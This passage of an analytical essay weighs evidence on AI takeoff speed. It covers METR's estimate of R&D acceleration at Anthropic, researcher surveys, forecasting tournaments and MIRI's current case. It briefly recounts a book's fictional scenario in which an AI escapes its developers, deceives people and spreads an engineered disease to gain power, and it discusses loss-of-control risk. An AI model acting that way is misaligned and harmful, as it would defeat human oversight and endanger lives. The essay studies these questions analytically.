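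The result is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, but that he would change his mind less if the AI won only in some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also explained that the test was a poor one because few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields therefore hardly applied. He thought most people working in deep learning would have given a higher figure than Yudkowsky's. One commenter who gave 30 percent said it was just an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. A person could hold that intuition and still expect a gradual takeoff.

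### AI that speeds up AI research

Evidence about AI's contribution to AI research is more directly relevant to the dispute, because Yudkowsky's original argument was about AI improving itself. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

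The main published estimate is that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

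If METR is right, AI is already part of a feedback loop. But a loop can lead to very different futures, depending on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose one unit is a year of progress at the old pace, and the pace has now reached two units a year. If the next doubling of the pace requires two more units, it will take a year, ignoring the speed-up along the way.

| Progress needed for each further doubling of the pace | Time the next three doublings take | Result |
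|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 units | 12, 6, 3 months | Every later doubling happens within two years |
| 2, 4, 8 units | 12, 12, 12 months | The pace doubles every year |
| 2, 8, 32 units | 1, 2, 4 years | The acceleration fades |

METR has measured roughly one doubling, and all three futures could begin that way. None of them includes a sudden jump in the curve, so even the explosion in the first row could be a gradual takeoff in the sense used here. METR's finding is therefore consistent with both a feedback loop and a gradual takeoff, in which, as Christiano argued, mediocre self-improvers come before great ones.

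The finding fits less well with Yudkowsky's reply that only about a month, or possibly an hour, would separate the two. If models that double the pace of research count as mediocre, the month has probably already passed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an Anthropic document published about six weeks earlier had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Yudkowsky could answer that models that still need human direction are not the self-improvers he meant.

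Whether the past year looks smooth also depends on which models an observer can see. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace stayed the same except for one step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos. When the company's internal models are included, the step becomes a general acceleration. Outsiders could therefore mistake a continuous takeoff for a sudden one because companies don't release everything they build.

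### How far smooth progress should move someone

Suppose that progress in AI has been smooth so far, ignoring the doubts above. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff might have given this a probability of 0.9. Someone who expects a sudden one might have given it 0.7, because the jump could still be to come. A person who began with equal confidence in the two views should now believe the gradual one with probability:

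(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45/0.80 ≈ 0.56

Evidence this strong moves a person who began at 50 percent only to about 56 percent, and one who began at 20 percent to about 24. Getting from 50 to 90 percent would take about nine independent pieces of such evidence, and successive points on the same graph are not independent. Two people can therefore reason correctly about the same years of smooth progress and still disagree.

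Somebody who expected a jump with a chance of about 11 percent a year could justify the figure of 0.7 after three years. Believers in a late jump also have a reason to expect no jumps before it, since they think that AI has to cross some threshold first. Suppose AI does a share f of research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at f = 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. If judgement is the part that people still do, an AI that acquired good judgement could suddenly remove most of the delay. Alexander imagines Christiano replying that research that needs a tiny amount of human work will come before research that needs none. The disagreement is then about whether f takes years or days to rise through the last few percent.

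A believer might say that smooth progress up to the threshold was certain. Changing 0.7 to 1.0 means the same evidence lowers the probability of the gradual view from 50 to about 47 percent. This is legitimate if the believer predicted smooth progress beforehand, and Yudkowsky did say in 2021 that he expected fairly steady growth until near the end. But in the same debate he repeatedly cited AlphaGo as an example of a jump. If such jumps support his view, years without them must count against it at least a little.

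The reply is unfalsifiable if the believer doesn't say where the threshold is. A believer could place it at AI that helps with research, then at AI that does most of the research, then at AI that does all of it, and assume after each year of smooth progress that the threshold is still ahead. Moving it once may be reasonable, but the believer should become less confident each time AI passes a proposed threshold without a jump. People who expect a gradual takeoff can make a similar mistake. After a jump, they can search for a quantity that rose smoothly throughout, and they will probably find one if they have enough to choose from.

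Christiano and Yudkowsky both named outcomes that would be evidence against their views. Yudkowsky thought two outcomes were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. One was that the world economy would double in a four-year period before the end of the world, and the other was that somebody would spend $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano offered a bet on economic growth that he would lose if, for example, output grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. He admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings until just before the end of the world.

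## Did people change their minds as the evidence came in?

The fourth test for an identity marker requires records of what people believed before and after the evidence arrived. Many such records exist for timelines, because AI researchers have answered the same survey questions for years and several forecasters have published revised dates. Far fewer exist for sudden jumps, and most of those are published arguments.

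### A premise that writers dropped

In 2019 Tom Adamczewski compared older and newer arguments for giving AI risk priority, in work done at the Future of Humanity Institute. He found three elements in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, a sudden jump in ability, and the conclusion that catastrophe is likely. Much of the argument depended on the jump, which explained how a single AI could become strong enough to take over, why developers couldn't learn by trial and error, and why an AI might behave well until nobody could stop it.

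Several later writers did not assume a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still thought AI deserved priority. Christiano and Grace argued that AIs with the wrong goals could spread through the economy and gradually push human values aside. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people care about. Adamczewski noted that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones, and that misuse, war and competition would rarely threaten humanity's existence.

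If people had started with the conclusion and looked for reasons afterwards, their arguments might well have changed in this way. But keeping a conclusion after losing one premise can also be reasonable, depending on how much the conclusion relied on that premise. Suppose someone gives a jump a 60 percent chance, and thinks catastrophe is 50 percent likely with a jump and 10 percent likely without one. Their risk estimate is:

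0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

If they lower the chance of a jump to 20 percent, the estimate falls to 18 percent, which is still high enough to make AI a priority. But if they still say 34 percent, they must now put the risk without a jump at 30 percent instead of 10, and they need a separate reason for that change.

Readers of Adamczewski's study offered some reasons. One thought a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough to be safe, but was increasingly unsure about anything faster. This reader thought AI accidents might get worse for decades while some countries banned the research and others sped it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. Another reader had the impression that many people who worried about a jump had always considered it less than 50 percent likely, but prepared for it because the stakes were so high. Those people could lower their estimate and still have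 enough reason to continue preparing.

A third reader suggested that the group had come to include different people. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but they weren't yet part of the community around AI risk. If such people joined later, the community's arguments could change without anyone changing their mind. This would again be selection, and comparing old and new texts by different writers can't rule it out.

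Ben Garfinkel, who separated "sudden emergence" from "explosive aftermath", thought the classic arguments fell well short of establishing a high risk. He compared them to a mathematical proof with a gap. A reader who finds the gap may still see the intuition behind the proof, and may find that it works without the faulty assumption. For Garfinkel, the intuition was that AI systems more powerful than people would be dangerous if their goals differed from ours, and that small but important differences might be hard to rule out. This intuition didn't involve a sudden jump. He admitted that he would probably still find something in it even if the newer arguments also had major problems, which shows how a belief can outlast the arguments for it.

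One of Garfinkel's critics on the EA Forum thought the old arguments were overextended rather than wrong. In the critic's view, early writers had a sound abstract argument that sufficiently capable AI would bring very fast progress, but they took it too literally and assumed the progress must happen suddenly and inside one system. Later writers added the missing details, as scientists do when a field is young. Garfinkel agreed that some of the old claims were correct but insufficient, though he didn't think this was true of the claim that there would be a sudden jump. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had both assumed that growth would become much faster, and had argued about how sudden and localised the change would be. If a sudden, localised change is unlikely, the classic arguments contained a mistaken premise as well as an incomplete one.

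In a LessWrong debate about the epistemology of AI risk, one participant concluded from such changes that people are bad at predicting which early research will help, and expected most useful safety work to happen once dangerous AI systems existed. Five or ten years earlier, writers on the site had commonly assumed that an advanced AI would maximise a utility function, a single numerical score for outcomes. They had also assumed that its first priority would be to make itself more intelligent, so some of them studied how an AI could rewrite itself without altering its goals. By the time of the debate, many people doubted the assumption about utility functions, and few outside MIRI worked on self-rewriting AI.

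Others replied that the discarded ideas might have been necessary steps towards better ones, and that researchers often leave a problem because progress is too hard. One, who had come to the subject through Bostrom's book and enjoyed looking for new problems, said it had become "almost taboo" to admit to working on anything that wasn't the most efficient way to reduce risk. If so, researchers felt some social pressure over what to work on, but it came from the community's concern with efficiency, not from either view of takeoff.

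The change in arguments is evidence against the idea that belief in sudden takeoff marked membership of the field. People should be reluctant to give up a belief that marks them as members, yet several prominent writers publicly argued against sudden takeoff and stayed in good standing. If any belief marked membership of the whole community, it was more likely the belief that AI deserves priority, which did not change.

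### Machine-learning researchers since 2016

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, using almost identical questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2023 answers with those from 2016 and 2022. The timelines question asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Separate questions asked what would happen after that point, so two respondents could give the same answers about the aftermath even if one expected it to begin in 2040 and the other in 2100.

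| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance that technological progress is dramatically faster 2 years later | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that it is dramatically faster 30 years later | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people at all professions 2 years later | 10% | 10% | 10% |
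| Chance that it is vastly better 30 years later | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

Timelines became 13 years shorter between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The median answers about how fast progress will be after AI reaches human level didn't change. None of these questions covered whether AI will reach that level in a jump, which was the main subject of the dispute between MIRI and Christiano.

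Opinion could have shifted somewhat even though the medians stayed stable. Under the explosion argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents judged whether this argument was correct by choosing one of five probability ranges, each about 20 points wide. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 12 percent of respondents in 2016 thought it "quite likely" to be correct, 17 percent "likely", 21 percent "about even", 24 percent "unlikely" and 26 percent "quite unlikely". The combined share of the top two answers could have risen from 29 percent to almost 50 without moving the median out of the middle range.

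Even if hardly anyone changed their minds, they may have been right not to. Fluent chatbots are good evidence that human-level AI is closer than people thought, but much weaker evidence about how fast research would go if AI did nearly all of it, since no AI was doing anything like that in 2023. The evidence about AI speeding up Anthropic's research came three years later, so a new wave of the survey would be a fairer test of whether people respond to evidence.

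Most of the survey's respondents belong to neither camp, so they are also a useful comparison for alignment researchers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace reports that only 10.3 percent had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. About 20,000 people received a deliberately vague invitation in 2023, and 15 percent took part. If people with no stake in the takeoff dispute shortened their timelines but didn't change their views on an intelligence explosion, the same pattern among alignment researchers wouldn't be a sign of group loyalty.

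Some of the answers suggest that respondents did not have firm views on timelines. Grace and colleagues asked half of them for probabilities at fixed years and the other half for years at fixed probabilities. The first group put human-level AI 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away, a bigger difference than the shift since 2022. Both surveys mixed the two versions, so the shift is still real. The forecast was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation, though the two events should be nearly the same.

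Forecasts for nearer milestones, such as folding laundry or writing simple code, also moved much less than the headline date, becoming only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that forecasts for 15 of 18 milestones had moved later since 2016. Distant dates have more room to move, but part of the 13-year shift may reflect a general impression that AI was taking off, without much detailed rethinking.

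Risk estimates didn't rise as timelines shortened, either. The median probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, and the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. So shorter timelines, faster takeoff and higher risk didn't move together among these researchers.

Each wave also surveyed a new sample, so the surveys show how the profession's opinion changed, not how individuals changed their minds. The title of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, indicates that forecast dates moved earlier again.

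Opinions about whether to slow AI progress may have changed too. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But the questions in the two surveys were worded differently, and a person can want a slowdown whichever kind of takeoff they expect.

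### Months of argument, little movement

Several months of direct argument did not bring AI experts and superforecasters to agreement about extinction risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts on global risks exchanged arguments. At the end, the median AI expert still gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent.

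The institute then ran a smaller project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent about eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, and neither side moved much towards the other.

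The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and that would change their minds. Even one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Such a small change would not necessarily be a sign of stubbornness, since a person who says in advance that a result would hardly move them isn't breaking Bayes' rule when it hardly does. But the two groups could still disagree about 2100 at the end of the decade.

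The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, which included a large fall in population or in people's well-being. The sceptics' median probability was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. The broader definition must explain part of this. The longer period probably matters too, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would transform the world. That is close to a disagreement about takeoff speed, although the project's questions didn't cover jumps.

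The sceptics' forecasts of AI progress proved inaccurate. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, greatly underestimated spending on training runs. These errors are a reason to trust the forecasters less on timelines, but they are only weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, since spending can exceed a forecast while growing smoothly.

Timelines are hard to test over short periods. When Epoch AI checked how well forecasters had predicted AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about whether high scores will lead to large effects on society. A year of results then gives neither side much reason to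 change its mind. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same problem when they looked for something to bet on.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel can follow the same people over time. In 2026 the institute repeated a question from the panel's first round, in the summer of 2025, about how AI will affect society by 2040. If it also asked the panel about sudden jumps more than once, it would provide the records of how individuals' views changed that the takeoff dispute lacks.

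### Forecasts at Oxford and Open Philanthropy

In 2017, eight staff members at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each date, without seeing one another's curves. Toby Ord kept records of the exercise and reported their median dates in the 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, 17 years away at the time.

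William MacAskill remembered 2017 as a year of alarm about timelines. A couple of leading safety researchers had begun to argue that AGI might be five years away, and DeepMind's Go programs had frightened people. He thought the researchers had been right about the importance of scaling but had expected AGI too soon, and he said his own timelines then had been wrong. Someone who already expected AGI in 2034 had little need to revise that after ChatGPT, so an unchanged forecast can mean that the person was early. In the exercise, colleagues at one small institute differed by as much as 55 years, which makes a strong local orthodoxy about timelines unlikely.

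Ajeya Cotra's revision is among the clearest public changes of mind. In August 2022, two years after her report on timelines, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. One of her reasons was that she had lowered the bar: AI that could automate AI research might be enough, because it would speed up whatever remained to be done. She published the change about three months before ChatGPT appeared, when, according to Yudkowsky, shortening timelines in public still lowered people's status, so it can't be explained by ChatGPT having made shorter timelines socially acceptable.

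Tom Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy is harder to interpret because it came out in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. It implied considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's original report. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Rohin Shah considered the cynical explanation that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until short timelines became respectable.

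Shah didn't believe that Open Philanthropy had suppressed Davidson's takeoff report and released it only when the mood changed. Its reports of this kind usually took more than a year, including a long final stage of outside review. Davidson's previous publications were from March and June 2021, so he had probably worked on takeoff for part of that year and nearly all of 2022. The cynic would also have to believe that, within two months, the leaders of a large and supposedly dysfunctional organisation noticed the new mood, changed their strategy and told their staff, and that somebody then retrieved the report, polished it and got it approved.

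This is a good argument against a deliberate change of policy after ChatGPT, and Cotra's revision makes such a policy even less plausible, since she published shorter timelines while working for the same organisation. But Shah hadn't watched this report being written and was reasoning from what he knew of other reports. Drafts sent to reviewers before December 2022 would settle most of the question, because if they contained the same conclusions, those conclusions can't have depended on ChatGPT.

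A mix-up in the same discussion shows how much a statement's value as evidence can depend on its date. Someone cited a statement by Holden Karnofsky about the odds of an AI takeover as evidence that Open Philanthropy had taken the danger seriously. Another participant pointed out that it was from December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, and so didn't count. It then emerged that the December post was quoting one from August, before the release, so the statement counted after all.

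Davidson's report is also a rare case in which thinking about takeoff changed someone's timelines. Shah thought Cotra's original dates were too late mainly because she left out the help that AI would give to research before it became transformative, and he credited Davidson with correcting this. Such early help is part of a "slow" takeoff, and it makes transformative AI arrive sooner. People who shortened their timelines for this reason were taking gradual takeoff more seriously, but an observer who assumed that short timelines go with sudden takeoff would have concluded the opposite.

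Shorter timelines aren't necessarily more accurate. One participant tried to compare Cotra's record with Yudkowsky's, using a 2017 bet and a December 2022 tweet, both partly jokes. The bet was at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and the tweet implied a date around 2028. The participant thought Yudkowsky would come out ahead if AI capable of killing everyone arrived before 2037, and Cotra if it arrived later. He or she gave the earlier outcome a 55 percent chance. Yudkowsky answered that a person can do better by saying "I don't know" than by saying a lot of wrong things. But the participant had a fair point about people who now expect AGI within a year or two. If they are wrong, some of their apparent learning from the evidence will have been overreaction.

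### What MIRI says now

Yudkowsky and Soares set out MIRI's present case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central argument relies less on rapid self-improvement than Yudkowsky's arguments did in 2008 and 2021. They argue that developers can test their methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but that the methods have to work once it is able to. In the book's fictional example, an AI escapes from its developers and gains power by deceiving people and spreading an engineered disease, and only later makes itself vastly more intelligent.

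MacAskill was disappointed by the book. He thought its argument implicitly relied on a future discontinuity in AI progress, and he had hoped that Yudkowsky and Soares would revise their outlook in light of recent developments in machine learning and criticism of their earlier arguments. The fourth test is based on this kind of accusation, that people kept a belief after the evidence changed.

The book's argument suggests a reply. However smoothly AI improves, some system must be the first that could defeat humanity if it tried, and nobody can fully rehearse that situation. Smooth progress therefore doesn't remove the divide between the time before that system and the time after it. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2021 that a small gain in ability could suddenly change an AI's behaviour, so he didn't invent this reply as a retreat once progress turned out to be smooth.

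The reply is sound but incomplete, because continuity still affects how much developers can learn about the first dangerous model from the last safe one. MacAskill can accept that there is a line between safe and dangerous models and still ask why Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident that nothing learned before it will hold after it. To justify near-certainty of disaster, they need either a large difference between the two models or a reason why small differences would defeat every alignment method. The second is a claim about how fragile those methods are, and the evidence for it would have to come from experiments on successive models, not from graphs of their capabilities.

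The older view deserves more credit for some parts than for others. A LessWrong commenter credited Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser with recognising, long before Open Philanthropy did, how strange and unstable the future could be. Another replied that Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of an AI quickly rewriting its own code had held up poorly, and that theories predicting a softer takeoff, with AI extending the long growth of human culture, had held up better.

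Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is a statement about timing and risk, and it is consistent with his earlier view, since he always held that a gradual takeoff could be very fast. It might sound like a move to Yudkowsky's side to anyone who took belief in gradual takeoff as a sign of optimism. Christiano's current probability of a hard takeoff would be better evidence, because it would show whether the Mathematical Olympiad result changed his mind as he had said it might.
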